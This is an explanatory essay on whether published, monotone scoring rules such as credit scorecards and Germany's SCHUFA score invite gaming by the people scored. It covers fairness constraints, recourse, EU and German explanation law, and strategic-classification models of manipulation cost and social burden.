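# Do Transparent Monotone Decision Rules Invite Gaming by the People They Score?

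## What is a transparent monotone decision rule, and what counts as gaming it?

A decision rule turns recorded facts about a person into a decision, such as whether to grant a loan, offer a college place or pay a benefit. Many such rules use a score. A rule is monotone when having more of something that should count in a person's favour never lowers the score, and transparent when the people it applies to know something usable about how it works. Lenders, schools and public agencies use rules with both properties because they seem fair, and because a refused applicant can understand and dispute the result. The worry is that people who know whether a higher or lower number helps them will also know how to manipulate it. Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification, in which decision rules are applied to people who know the rule and adjust to it.

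### A small loan scorecard

Suppose a lender scores applicants on four recorded facts, or features.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | none 40, one 20, more 0 |
| Accounts in good standing | 5 each, up to 20 |
| Savings on the day of application | 1 for every €250, up to 20 |
| Other credit applications in the past year | none 20, one 10, more 0 |

The lender adds up the points and lends to anyone who reaches the cut-off of 70. An applicant with no missed payments, one account, €1,250 in savings and one other application gets 40 + 5 + 5 + 10 = 60, so the lender refuses her.

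The lender wants to know whether she will repay. Nobody can observe that on the day she applies, so the lender uses her savings balance as a proxy, which is a feature used in place of something the decision-maker cares about but cannot observe directly. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, by the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2019), describes proxies at three levels. First, recorded data stand in for the facts, and a clerk may have entered the data incorrectly. Second, the computed prediction stands in for this person's true prospects, although the formula comes from data about other people. Third, the predicted outcome stands in for what the decision-maker ideally wants to know, as in the paper's example of a parole board that worries about violent crime but has to rely on predictions of rearrest. Applicants have no say in which outcome the formula predicts and rarely have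 access to the databases, so they can usually change only the behaviour that the features record.

### Monotone, with everything else fixed

Call the feature of interest z and all the other features x. In the definition that Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, use, a score f is monotone in z if

f(x, z + d) ≥ f(x, z)

for every d above 0 and every choice of x and z. Where the score has a slope, the slope in z is never negative. Flat stretches are fine: on the scorecard, savings above €5,000 earn nothing more. For a feature that should count against people, such as missed payments, the inequality turns round. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, compare whole profiles instead: someone with more of every feature must do at least as well. A rule that is monotone in each feature separately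 meets that condition too, since one can climb from the lower profile to the higher one a feature at a time and the score never drops on the way.

A monotone rule guarantees that improving a feature won't lower the score if all other features stay fixed, but a single action often changes several features. Suppose the refused applicant opens another account to gain 5 points. Applying for it is her second application of the year, which loses her 10 points, so her score falls from 60 to 55 even though the scorecard is monotone in every feature.

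### Three properties that monotonicity does not bring with it

People often confuse monotone rules with linear, interpretable or transparent ones. A linear rule multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. Its score always moves in one direction as a feature rises, but that direction may be wrong, because a fitted weight on savings can be negative. The scorecard above is monotone but not linear, because its points come in steps and stop at a cap.

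A decision rule is interpretable if a person can follow how it turns features into a score, and transparent if the people it scores know anything about that process. A ten-line scorecard kept in a locked drawer is interpretable but secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, similarly distinguish deliberate secrecy from technical inscrutability, where even experts cannot fully follow the computation. A secret, inscrutable model can still be monotone, and Wang and Gupta point to established methods for training neural networks and decision trees under a monotonicity constraint. Without that constraint, models can behave in ways nobody intended. For example, a network trained on law school data gave some students lower scores for having better grades.

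The German credit bureau SCHUFA, which has data on about 68 million people, uses the opposite combination, a rule that is published but not monotone. BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score* gives 17 March 2026 as the new score's start date. The score runs from 100 to 999 points, and SCHUFA describes it as a plain sum over twelve criteria, one of which is the age of a person's oldest credit card. According to SCHUFA, someone with no card gets 24 points because there is no credit risk, while someone with a brand-new card gets 0. The points then rise to 14 after six months, 23 after a year, 59 after five years and 81 after fifteen.

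Among cardholders, the criterion is monotone in the age of the card. It is not monotone in whether someone holds a card, because a new card is worse than none and an old card is better. Bank contracts follow the same pattern. SCHUFA gives 18 points for having no contract, 0 for a new one, 12 after a year and 69 after twenty years.

A first card also brings an inquiry from the bank. For inquiries and new contracts over the past twelve months, SCHUFA awards 117 points for none and 82 for one. So a person with an older bank account, no card and no recent inquiries loses 24 + 35 = 59 points on these two criteria by taking out a card. After a year the inquiry no longer counts and she is one point below where she started, and after five years she is 35 points above.

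### How much people know

Transparency comes in degrees. The refused applicant can do quite different things with each.

| What the lender reveals | What she can work out |
|---|---|
| The direction in which each feature counts | More savings would help, by an unknown amount |
| The main reasons for her refusal | Low savings and few accounts cost her the most |
| The weights | Every €250 adds a point, but she does not know how many points she needs |
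| The full formula and the cut-off | Another €2,500 in savings gets her the loan |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is large. Cofone and Strandburg observe that banks and credit bureaus disclose their features but not the exact weights, and that even a linear rule is hard to game with only that information. Disclosing only the direction of each feature's effect also requires a monotone rule. If the rule is not monotone, a feature may have no single direction to disclose. For example, getting a credit card is bad for a person's SCHUFA score this year but good for their score in five years.

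SCHUFA's disclosure falls just short of what the last row describes. SCHUFA says people can calculate their score themselves from their own data, but a bank uses the score alongside other information and sets its own threshold. An applicant can therefore know her exact score and still not know whether she will get the loan. vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, lists this among the problems it wants lawmakers to address.

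A public formula can also leave some people no wiser about their own score. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) collects complaints that advice centres received between March and May, including one from a consumer in Saxony who could not tell which factors had changed his rating or how to improve it. The centres record such cases because they are striking, so the complaints do not show how common the problem is.

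### Gaming, improvement and correcting a mistake

Imagine three applicants who each score 60 points and have read the full scorecard. Each needs €2,500 more in savings. Anna borrows it from her brother and returns it the day after the lender approves her. Ben cuts his spending and saves €250 a month for ten months. Carla has had the money for years at a foreign bank whose records the lender does not check, and she transfers it. All three now show €3,750 in savings and score 70.

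Anna is gaming the rule. Ben has improved, at least if ten months of thrift make him more likely to repay. Carla was a good risk all along and has corrected the rule's mistake about her. The lender cannot tell the three apart. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) models this difficulty by making people's true qualification depend on their mix of improvement and gaming, while giving the classifier only their reported feature values.

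Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as socially undesirable strategic behaviour that brings people unwarranted good outcomes. They exclude both improving one's eligibility and avoiding an unjustified refusal, so only Anna counts. Other definitions cover more people. The legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, whom Cofone and Strandburg quote, call it gaming when behaviour shifts the algorithm's estimate "without causing any change to the key characteristic" being measured. That includes Carla, who is no more likely to repay than she was before the transfer. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, describe gaming as attempts to get a better outcome than the system's design intended. Classical models of strategic classification cannot represent Ben, because they let people change their features but not whether they deserve approval. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous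 Improvements* (2026) notes this assumption before dropping it. A study that counts every change of feature as gaming will find more of it than one that uses Cofone and Strandburg's definition.

The narrower definition is better for judging whether a rule does harm, but it requires somebody to say what a person deserves independently of the rule, and most refused applicants will think the rule was wrong about them. Cofone and Strandburg accept some awkward consequences of this definition. Suppose a prisoner who will not be violent, but might well be rearrested over drugs, wins parole by lying about an addiction. They count this as error correction, because violence was what the board cared about. They concede that this is controversial.

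Whether behaviour looks like gaming also depends on who sets the standard. Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation*, distinguish between what society wants in a candidate, what the evaluator wants, and what it takes to pass the test. They imagine a capable law graduate from a modest background who takes golf lessons because elite firms treat golf as a sign of "fit". A firm that uses golf to keep hiring the same sort of people might well feel cheated, but society gets the competent lawyer it wanted. By Cofone and Strandburg's definition, the graduate has not gamed the rule, and the fault lies with the firm's criterion.

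### Three hard cases

*Opening an account only to lengthen a credit file.* Someone takes out a credit card and leaves it unused while it ages. SCHUFA awards points for age on the grounds that an older card is longer proof of someone meeting their obligations, but a card that never produces a bill is weak evidence of that. Whether this counts as gaming depends on whether the cardholder is a reliable payer. A reliable payer who never needed credit is making up for a gap in the rule, much as Carla did. vzbv records a complaint from someone in that position, who asks why people who saw no need for a card should score worse. An unreliable payer who does the same thing is gaming. Someone who uses the card and settles it every month supplies real evidence, though the age criterion gives her no more points than if she had left it unused.

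*Retaking an admissions test.* Laufer and colleagues mention a student who slept badly before a maths test and scored below her ability. Retaking the test corrects that, while a higher score after a summer of study reflects improvement. Coaching is harder to classify. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the testing scholar Daniel Koretz, who lists seven kinds of test preparation, from working more effectively to cheating, and puts coaching next to cheating. Even a student who learns nothing between attempts can benefit from retaking the test if a college counts only the best result, because another attempt can never lower the score. If luck makes results vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 points, the best of three attempts will on average be about 25 points above the student's true level. Averaging the attempts would remove that advantage.

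Kleinberg and Raghavan report Virginia Eubanks's argument that if a child welfare risk tool counts a family's use of food stamps or public housing, families may avoid that help for fear of being labelled high risk. A safe family that does this has avoided an unjustified label, so it has not gamed the tool, but its children may be eating worse. Its behaviour meets only half of Cofone and Strandburg's definition of gaming, because it is socially undesirable but the outcome it wins is not unwarranted. If the family is dangerous, the lower score is unwarranted too, and the family has lost support it needed. Sorting behaviour into gaming and not gaming misses the largest harm in this case, which is the help that people give up. vzbv heard a milder version from consumers who feel forced to weigh changing provider against the effect on their score.

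### Publication and monotonicity

Publishing a rule tells people how they are scored, while making it monotone guarantees that changing one feature in the right direction never worsens their score if the other features stay the same. A rule can be published without being monotone, as SCHUFA's is, or be monotone but secret, so transparency and monotonicity may affect gaming differently. Their effects are hard to separate because real reforms usually change several things at once. SCHUFA published its formula and cut some 250 data points to twelve criteria in the same step, so if Germans now began opening cards to let them age, we could not tell from the numbers alone whether publication or the simpler formula had prompted them.

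## What do people gain when a score must be monotone and explained?

Some gaming is worth tolerating only if people benefit from monotone, explained scores. In 2020, Wang and Gupta, then both at Google, argued for monotonicity on fairness grounds, starting from two social norms. "Do not penalize good attributes" means a law school should not reject a student because her grades were better. "Favor the less fortunate" means that if two schools apply for the same grant and differ only in how poor their pupils are, the one with poorer pupils should not rank lower.

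Both norms require a score that is monotone in some feature z. For law school places, z is a merit, such as a grade average, while for school grants it is a disadvantage, such as the poverty of the pupils. People therefore have an incentive to look accomplished in the first case and poor in the second.

### What unconstrained models do

Wang and Gupta trained several models to predict whether a law student would pass the bar exam, using only her undergraduate grade average and her score on the law school admission test (LSAT). They imagined a school using the prediction to award places or scholarships. Even with 19,064 training records for two features, their neural network ranked a grade average of 2.7 above one of 3.5 among students with an LSAT score of 15. Among students with a 2.5 average, it ranked an LSAT score of 10 above one of 15. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small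 decision trees, produced similar reversals.

This can happen even when every record is correct. In parts of the range with few students, a flexible model bends to fit those few. Wang and Gupta also imagine a large university that gives every student a 2.7, so that a grade average of 2.7 would mostly indicate where someone had studied.

A model constrained to rise with both features got 94.97% of test cases right, against 94.80% to 94.89% for three unconstrained models. The constraint doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy, but this is a weak test. About 95% of students in the bar passage study behind the data eventually passed, so a model that predicted a pass for everyone would have done about as well.

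Their more informative credit experiment used records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card holders. The unconstrained model rated people five or six months behind on their bills as safer than people two or three months behind. Only 122 training examples were three or more months overdue, so the default rates there were mostly noise. Adding one monotonicity constraint to a model with two features raised test accuracy from 81.55% to 81.60%. Adding six constraints to a model with 24 features lowered it from 82.02% to 80.86%.

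Wang and Gupta attributed that fall to random variation in the sample, because accuracy on the training data had barely changed. Their explanation is doubtful, because the fall amounts to about 70 of the roughly 6,000 people in the test set, and *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) found a small but statistically significant loss on the same Taiwanese data with three other modelling tools.

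### Fair to individuals, less so to groups

A monotone rule protects people when they are compared with others like them, but it guarantees much less about averages. Suppose a college scores applicants on their extracurricular activities and gives students from poorer schools five extra points.

| Weekly activities | Score, poorer school | Score, richer school | Share of poorer students | Share of richer students |
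|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few hours | 40 | 35 | 80% | 20% |
| Many hours | 80 | 75 | 20% | 80% |

A student from a poorer school always scores higher than a student from a richer school who does the same activities. But students from poorer schools average 48 points and those from richer schools average 67, because most students from poorer schools have little time for activities. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

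Wang and Gupta prove that monotonicity puts a limit on the gap:

average score of richer students ≤ C × average score of poorer students

For each level of activity, we divide the share of richer students at that level by the share of poorer students at that level. C is the largest of these ratios. Here C is 80/20 = 4, so the theorem caps the richer students' average at 4 × 48 = 192. The scale stops at 80, so this cap has no effect. The bound is useful only when the two groups have similar profiles.

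More reassuringly, they also show that replacing a model with the closest monotone one never widens the gap between two groups to the disadvantage of the less fortunate. With three or more groups, the average gap can't grow, though the gap between one pair can. Equal averages don't protect individuals, because a model can treat two groups identically on average and still score a poorer student below an otherwise identical richer one.

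Wang and Gupta trained models on 619,327 projects from DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers ask the public to fund classroom projects. They required the models to favour poorer schools and projects that reached more students. Without this constraint, a model with two features picked projects from some better-off group of schools up to 0.70 percentage points more often than projects from a poorer group. The constraint cut that gap to 0.02 points. In a model with 28 features, the gap shrank less, from 0.75 to 0.26 points, presumably because rich and poor schools can differ in many more ways. Predictive performance hardly changed in either model. The gaps were tiny to begin with, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

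### Advice that cannot backfire

A refused applicant wants to know what would get her accepted. Recourse is a change she can make that would turn the refusal into an acceptance, and monotonicity makes advice about recourse much safer to follow.

The applicant who scored 60 on the small loan scorecard had €1,250 in savings and needed 70 to reach the cut-off. Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard's savings line with one that a model has learned from past loans. Few past borrowers had between €4,000 and €6,000 in savings, and by chance several of them defaulted.

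| Savings | Points | Her total |
|---|---|---|
| Under €2,000 | 5 | 60 |
| €2,000 to €3,999 | 15 | 70 |
| €4,000 to €5,999 | 8 | 63 |
| €6,000 or more | 20 | 75 |

The lender writes to her, correctly, that she would have got the loan with €3,000 in savings. She assumes, as almost anyone would, that more savings cannot hurt, so she saves €4,500 to be safe and applies again. This time she gets 63 points and is refused again. The easiest way for her to qualify now is to get rid of €501, which would bring her score back to 70 points without making her any more likely to repay.

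A general explanation would not have protected her. The lender could have told her that savings raise the score on average, which is also true but does not hold for someone going from €3,000 to €4,500. Only advice that named both ends of the band would have been safe.

Under a monotone rule, if €3,000 is enough, then so is any larger sum, provided the other features stay the same. The advice to raise a feature may be useless because its points have reached their cap, or insufficient because she needed points elsewhere too, but following it cannot by itself lower her score.

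A monotone rule also makes it safer to dispute an error. Contestability is a person's ability to learn the grounds of a decision, show that it is wrong and have it changed. If an applicant's file omits some of her savings, she can demand a correction under a monotone rule without first working out whether it would make her lose the loan. Under SCHUFA's formula, a new credit card scores worse than none, so someone whose new card is missing from her file has a reason not to report it.

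A monotone rule still gives people no credit for merits it leaves out. One complaint that vzbv collected came from a man with more than €300,000 in liquid savings and no debts, who felt that a SCHUFA score of 695 had harmed him. SCHUFA doesn't hold data on people's savings, so no constraint on how the score treats its recorded features could have helped him.

### Recent and serious lapses should count more

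Ordinary monotonicity compares different amounts of the same feature. People also have firm views about how different features should compare with one another, and *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (Chen and Ye, 2023) turns two of these views into constraints.

The first concerns time. Let r be the number of payments a borrower missed in the past two years, o the number she missed before that, and p her predicted risk of default. Chen and Ye require that whenever r and o are equal,

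p(r, o + c) ≤ p(r + c, o)

for every c above 0. An extra recent lapse must raise the predicted risk at least as much as an extra old one. They call this weak pairwise monotonicity. It applies only where r equals o because the fifth recent lapse might tell a lender less than the first old one. They defend it as a matter of opportunity, since people should be able to recover from their past.

When one feature is more severe than another, Chen and Ye drop the condition that the two counts be equal and call the result strong pairwise monotonicity. One more payment over 60 days late should always count at least as heavily against a person as one more payment 30 to 59 days late. Their small example shows how a rule can be monotone in each feature and still violate strong pairwise monotonicity.

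| Borrower's record | True risk of default | Risk according to an additive model |
|---|---|---|
| One payment 30–59 days late | 20% | 20% |
| One payment over 60 days late | 30% | 30% |
| One of each | 35% | 50% |
| Two payments over 60 days late | 40% | 40% |

The additive model sums a separate contribution from each count. It fits the training data perfectly because nobody in those data has one late payment of each kind. But a borrower with that record can lower her predicted risk from 50% to 40% by waiting another month to pay the more recent bill. Chen and Ye add that the lender may never discover the mistake from its data, because borrowers who know the rule will avoid the one record that would reveal it.

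Scorecards are prone to this problem because their points usually level off. Once a borrower has so many serious delays that another wouldn't lower her score, while a mild delay still would, she can raise her score by turning a mild delay into a serious one. Chen and Ye prove a general version for smooth additive rules. If the effect of the serious feature is flat anywhere, the rule can satisfy strong pairwise monotonicity only if the milder feature has no effect at all. They propose scoring the two features jointly. This gives up some of the simplicity of a sum, so a lender may have to choose between a rule that people can add up on paper and one that never rewards them for paying later.

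### What the constraint costs, and who pays

Koklev measured how much accuracy models lose under constraints, using five public datasets. For each dataset, he trained models with and without constraints in three popular software libraries, using the same data and searching over the same settings. His main measure is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. To check the predicted probabilities themselves, he also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The losses below are relative changes, averaged over the three libraries.

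| Dataset | Training records | Features constrained | Loss in AUC | Worsening of Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

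A 1.1% loss would lower an AUC of 0.800 to 0.791. A lender with a large portfolio and a few well-chosen constraints would struggle to notice the difference. The German result is too noisy to interpret, since the test set had only 300 people and the estimates were compatible with no effect.

The Polish figures, which concern companies, are the serious exception. With 41 constraints and only about 350 bankruptcies in the training data, the models ranked companies slightly worse and predicted probabilities much less accurately. A bank that only accepts or rejects loans could tolerate this, but a bank that sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities would misprice them. Some of the constraints may also have been wrong, because financial ratios may not be as reliably good or bad as textbooks suggest, a possibility Koklev also raises.

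An average loss can hide who gains and who loses. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues, 2025) compared borrowers' estimated default risks with and without constraints, using data from Lending Club, an American platform for loans between individuals. The constraints pulled the estimates towards the mean. The estimates fell most for people who defaulted, which explains why the constrained model predicted less well.

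So the people who gain most are borrowers who will not repay. A lower risk estimate may get them a loan, but a loan they can't repay may not help them. If estimates move towards the mean, the safest borrowers must look slightly riskier, and they would pay more interest wherever rates follow estimated risk. Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that in principle the constraints would not harm people's access to credit. That is plausible for loan approval, since Koklev found that the constraint reduced performance only slightly on Lending Club data, but it doesn't settle how the price of loans would change.

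### Why people need to know the rules

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends explanation on grounds that don't depend on accuracy. She argues that people have a basic interest in informed self-advocacy, meaning the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to further them within an institution. People who don't know the rules can do neither well. A loan applicant who doesn't know them can't tell whether to build up savings or pay off a card before she applies. If she is refused, she can't tell whether a clerk entered the wrong figure, the bank departed from its own policy, or the policy is one she should protest.

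To plan, she needs to know the general rule in advance, whereas to complain, she needs to know how the lender applied it to her. Monotonicity helps her plan because she can act on the direction in which each feature counts without knowing the weights. Gaming still counts against explanation in Vredenburgh's argument, however, because an interest can ground a right only if it outweighs the burdens that protecting it places on other people.

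The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale had already argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation, so a right to one may give an appearance of control without changing the system. Vredenburgh's informed self-advocate would then be rare and probably well-off.

vzbv's complaints bear this out to some extent. One consumer wanted to correct the date from which SCHUFA had recorded him at his address, and learned that he would have to buy an official certificate first. Another sent a letter in early April and had heard nothing a month later. These people knew their rights and tried to use them.

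Still, the objection counts more against relying on individuals than against explanation itself. Advice centres can read a published rule on behalf of thousands of people, and journalists can test it. Edwards and Veale's point also strengthens the case for monotonicity, because a constraint inside the model protects people who never ask for an explanation. Paying a bill early can't lower a borrower's score, whether or not she has heard of data protection law.

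### The law on explanations at the end of 2026

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Article 15 gives people access to their data and, for such decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

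On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the score is decisive for what the lender then does, according to a summary by the law firm Heuking (2026). The ruling rejected the credit bureaus' earlier defence that they only supplied a number and the bank made the decision.

Case C-203/22, which the court decided on 27 February 2025, concerned an Austrian who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed material to a court or regulator,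 which then weighs the interests on both sides.

That suggestion describes the kind of letter that misled the applicant with €4,500. A "what if" explanation can satisfy the court and still mislead the person who receives it, unless the rule behind it is monotone.

Two months later, a German regional court required a more detailed explanation in LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025). The defendant had to tell a woman, for each item of data, what her score would have been without it. If several similar items made no difference individually, the defendant had to calculate her score without the whole group. On the small loan scorecard, for example, accounts in good standing stop earning points after the fourth. For someone with five, removing any one changes nothing, so each would appear to add nothing, although together they add 20 points.

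Germany's Federal Court of Justice then ruled, on 21 October 2026, that people can claim such a detailed explanation only once a score has had real consequences for a contract. It set aside four judgments against SCHUFA and sent the cases back. *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that SCHUFA therefore need not provide any further information for now. The lower court in Dresden had required SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of its criteria almost automatically, according to *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026).

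It also made those consequences easier to prove. If a bureau sends a score and a refusal follows promptly, courts will now presume that the score caused the refusal, and the customer no longer needs to obtain the bank's internal files. Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that the court has turned a right of self-determination into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. In Vredenburgh's terms, the rulings help people to complain but do little to help them plan. SCHUFA's newly published formula gives people some help with planning, but the rulings do not require any other bureau to publish one.

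A new section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) took effect on 20 November 2026. In June, vzbv had described it as the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring. Germany's data protection authorities read it more narrowly in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), adopted six days after the section took effect. They say it creates an exception to the ban in Article 22 of the GDPR but does not by itself permit anyone to process personal data, so a bureau still needs a separate ground under Article 6. If the bureau relies on its own legitimate interests, it should take account of section 37a's lists of restrictions, even for scores that do not lead to automated decisions.

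According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026), a short notice on a business news site, those restrictions keep age, sex, names, account movements and address data out of credit scores. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) had objected to the draft's ban on address data because it allowed no exceptions. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as a permission with conditions, but the German authorities still treated it as a prohibition a year later.

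American law is more mechanical. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It may not simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. If the lender used a credit score from a bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose that score and the key factors that lowered it.

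Under the official commentary on Regulation B, these adverse-action notices need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". With a monotone rule, the applicant can infer the missing direction. If the applicant with €4,500 received a notice that listed only "savings", she would almost certainly conclude that she had saved too little.

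### A one-sided rule about age

The same American act contains something close to Wang and Gupta's constraint. Lenders may use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but they may not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant, which Regulation B defines as someone aged 62 or over. A value counts as negative if it is lower than the one for the most favoured younger age group. With age as the feature, that means

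f(x, a) ≥ f(x, b)

for every age a of 62 or more, every age b below 62 and every set of other features x. A value also counts as negative if it is less favourable than the lender's own experience warrants.

Suppose a lender gives 10 points to applicants under 30, 25 points to those aged 30 to 44, and 20 points to those aged 45 to 61. It must give at least 25 points to everyone aged 62 or over, and more if its records show that older borrowers repay even better. It may keep the drop from 25 to 20 in middle age, so the law does not require the score to be monotone in age. The amendments to Regulation B that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 would not change this rule or the notice requirements. They dealt with other matters, such as unintended discrimination.

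If Mittelstand Cafe's summary is right, Germany has instead removed age from credit scores, so older people can get neither a bonus nor a penalty for their age. Neither approach covers features that are only correlated with age. A 22-year-old complained to an advice centre in Saxony that SCHUFA had marked him down for circumstances normal at his age, such as recent contracts and a recent address.

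## How far will people go to raise a published score, and who bears the cost?

People can see from a published rule which features to raise, but raising them takes money, time or risk. Cofone and Strandburg argue that people will game a rule only if they can change some feature enough to alter the outcome and the burden on them is small enough. Computer scientists have built that condition into a mathematical game in which the usual defence against gaming can work, but much of the burden of that defence falls on people who deserved a loan all along.

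### Jury and Contestant

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that pupils do better at school if their parents own many books. A school could select pupils by the number of books at home, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with books nobody reads. The paper models this as a game between a designer, Jury, and the person she judges, Contestant.

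1. Jury publishes a rule f, which gives every possible set of features either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
2. Contestant has features x. He may change them to any y at a manipulation cost c(x, y), and he chooses the y that makes f(y) − c(x, y) as large as possible. This is his best response.
3. Jury sees only y. Her decision counts as correct if it is the right one for x.

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 1 − (−1) = 2 to Contestant. If the rule already accepts him, he changes nothing. Otherwise he finds the least costly change to his features that would get him accepted, and he makes it if it costs him less than 2. Jury knows the costs, so she can predict how everyone will respond and publish the rule that will make the most correct decisions after they do.

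Because Jury wants the right decision for people's original features, the model leaves no room for improvement like Ben's.

### What Jury can achieve

Jury's prospects depend on the shape of the costs. The good news in the paper concerns separable costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which assigns a cost to each set of features. When Contestant moves to a higher-cost set, his cost is the difference between the two, and moving to a lower-cost set is free. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs as much as buying 50 books.

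For separable costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can get as close as she likes to the best accuracy any rule could achieve against gaming, provided she knows the cost function and has a sample of people for whom she knows the right decision. Contestant cares only about the lowest-cost set of features that Jury accepts, and everyone who can reach it for less than 2 gets in, whatever the rest of the rule looks like. So Jury loses nothing by accepting every set of features above some cost t. She can find a good t by trying the values that make a difference in her sample and counting the errors each would leave after gaming. When costs are linear, such a rule weights each feature by what it costs to raise.

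The guarantee is limited because even the best accuracy achievable against gaming may be poor. If every change were free, any rule that accepted somebody would accept everybody, so Jury could only accept or refuse the whole population.

For costs in general, finding a rule very close to the best one is NP-hard, even if the costs behave like ordinary distances and Jury knows the right decision for every person. No method can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a population in which every change costs either 1.5, which makes it worth making, or 2.5, which doesn't, so anyone who could find the best rule quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly. The result concerns worst cases and rules very close to the best, so it leaves open whether a fast method could always get within, say, one percentage point of the best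 accuracy.

Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 user tips from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier once spammers gamed even a little, and still did when the assumed costs of gaming were wrong. But the spammers' responses came from a formula rather than from real spammers, so the experiment tests the method but not the assumption that people play a best response.

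### Buying the cheapest points

With a published points system, the best response is easy to work out. Suppose a rule gives w points for each unit of a feature, and each unit costs c. A point then costs c/w. If the price never changes, a person gets the most for her money by raising only the feature with the lowest c/w. She stops at the cut-off, because further points gain her nothing. If acceptance is worth V to her, she goes ahead whenever

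(points she is short) × (lowest c/w) ≤ V.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove this in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* and call it the "bang for your buck" principle. They assume that no feature has a negative weight, so their rule is monotone as well as published.

Suppose a lender gives 3 points for each year of on-time payment and 2 for each open account, and sets the cut-off at 30 points. A loan is worth €600 to each applicant.

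| Feature | Points | Cost | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more open account | 2 | €100 | €50 |
| One more year of on-time payment | 3 | €450 | €150 |

A year of payments earns more points than an account, but nobody will buy extra years because points from accounts cost a third as much. Points from accounts cost €50 each, so €600 buys 12, and everyone who is up to 12 points short will open accounts. This assumes that someone exactly 12 points short, who only breaks even, goes ahead. An applicant with six years of payments and three accounts scores 24, so she opens three more accounts for €300 and stops at 30.

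The lender wanted people with a true score of at least 30, meaning their score before they responded to the rule. It now lends to everyone with a true score of 18 or more. If the model is right, almost nobody should score between 18 and 29 after responding to the rule, and many people should score 30 or 31.

The all-or-nothing choice of accounts depends on each account having the same price. If the sixth account is much harder to get than the first, people will spread their effort. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, show that when costs rise with the square of the change, a person raises every feature that earns points, each in proportion to its weight divided by its cost.

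### Raising the cut-off

The lender's obvious defence is to raise the cut-off by the 12 points that people can buy, to 42. Someone with a true score of 30 can still reach that by opening six new accounts. Someone with 29 would need seven, which cost €700, so she gives up. The lender again lends to exactly the people it wanted.

Those people are worse off, however. The applicant with a true score of 30 used to get her loan without spending anything, and now she has to spend €600 on accounts, which is all the loan is worth to her. By Cofone and Strandburg's definition she isn't gaming, since she deserves the loan. Only people who start at 42 or above avoid the cost.

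The defence also assumes that everyone can open accounts for €100. Suppose some people pay €200 per account, perhaps because banks charge them higher fees or they have to take unpaid time off to apply. For €600 they can add only 6 points, so they need a true score of 36 to reach the new cut-off.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, propose a measure of what such defences cost. The social burden of a rule is the average, over all deserving people, of the least that each would have to spend to be accepted:

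social burden = E[cheapest route to acceptance | deserving].

It includes people who would decide the expense isn't worth it and stay away. The table shows the burden for five deserving people with true scores of 30, 34, 38, 42 and 46, first with accounts costing €100 and then €200.

| Cut-off | Lowest true score that gets a loan (€100 accounts) | Social burden | Lowest true score that gets a loan (€200 accounts) | Social burden |
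|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | €0 | 24 | €0 |
| 36 | 24 | €80 | 30 | €160 |
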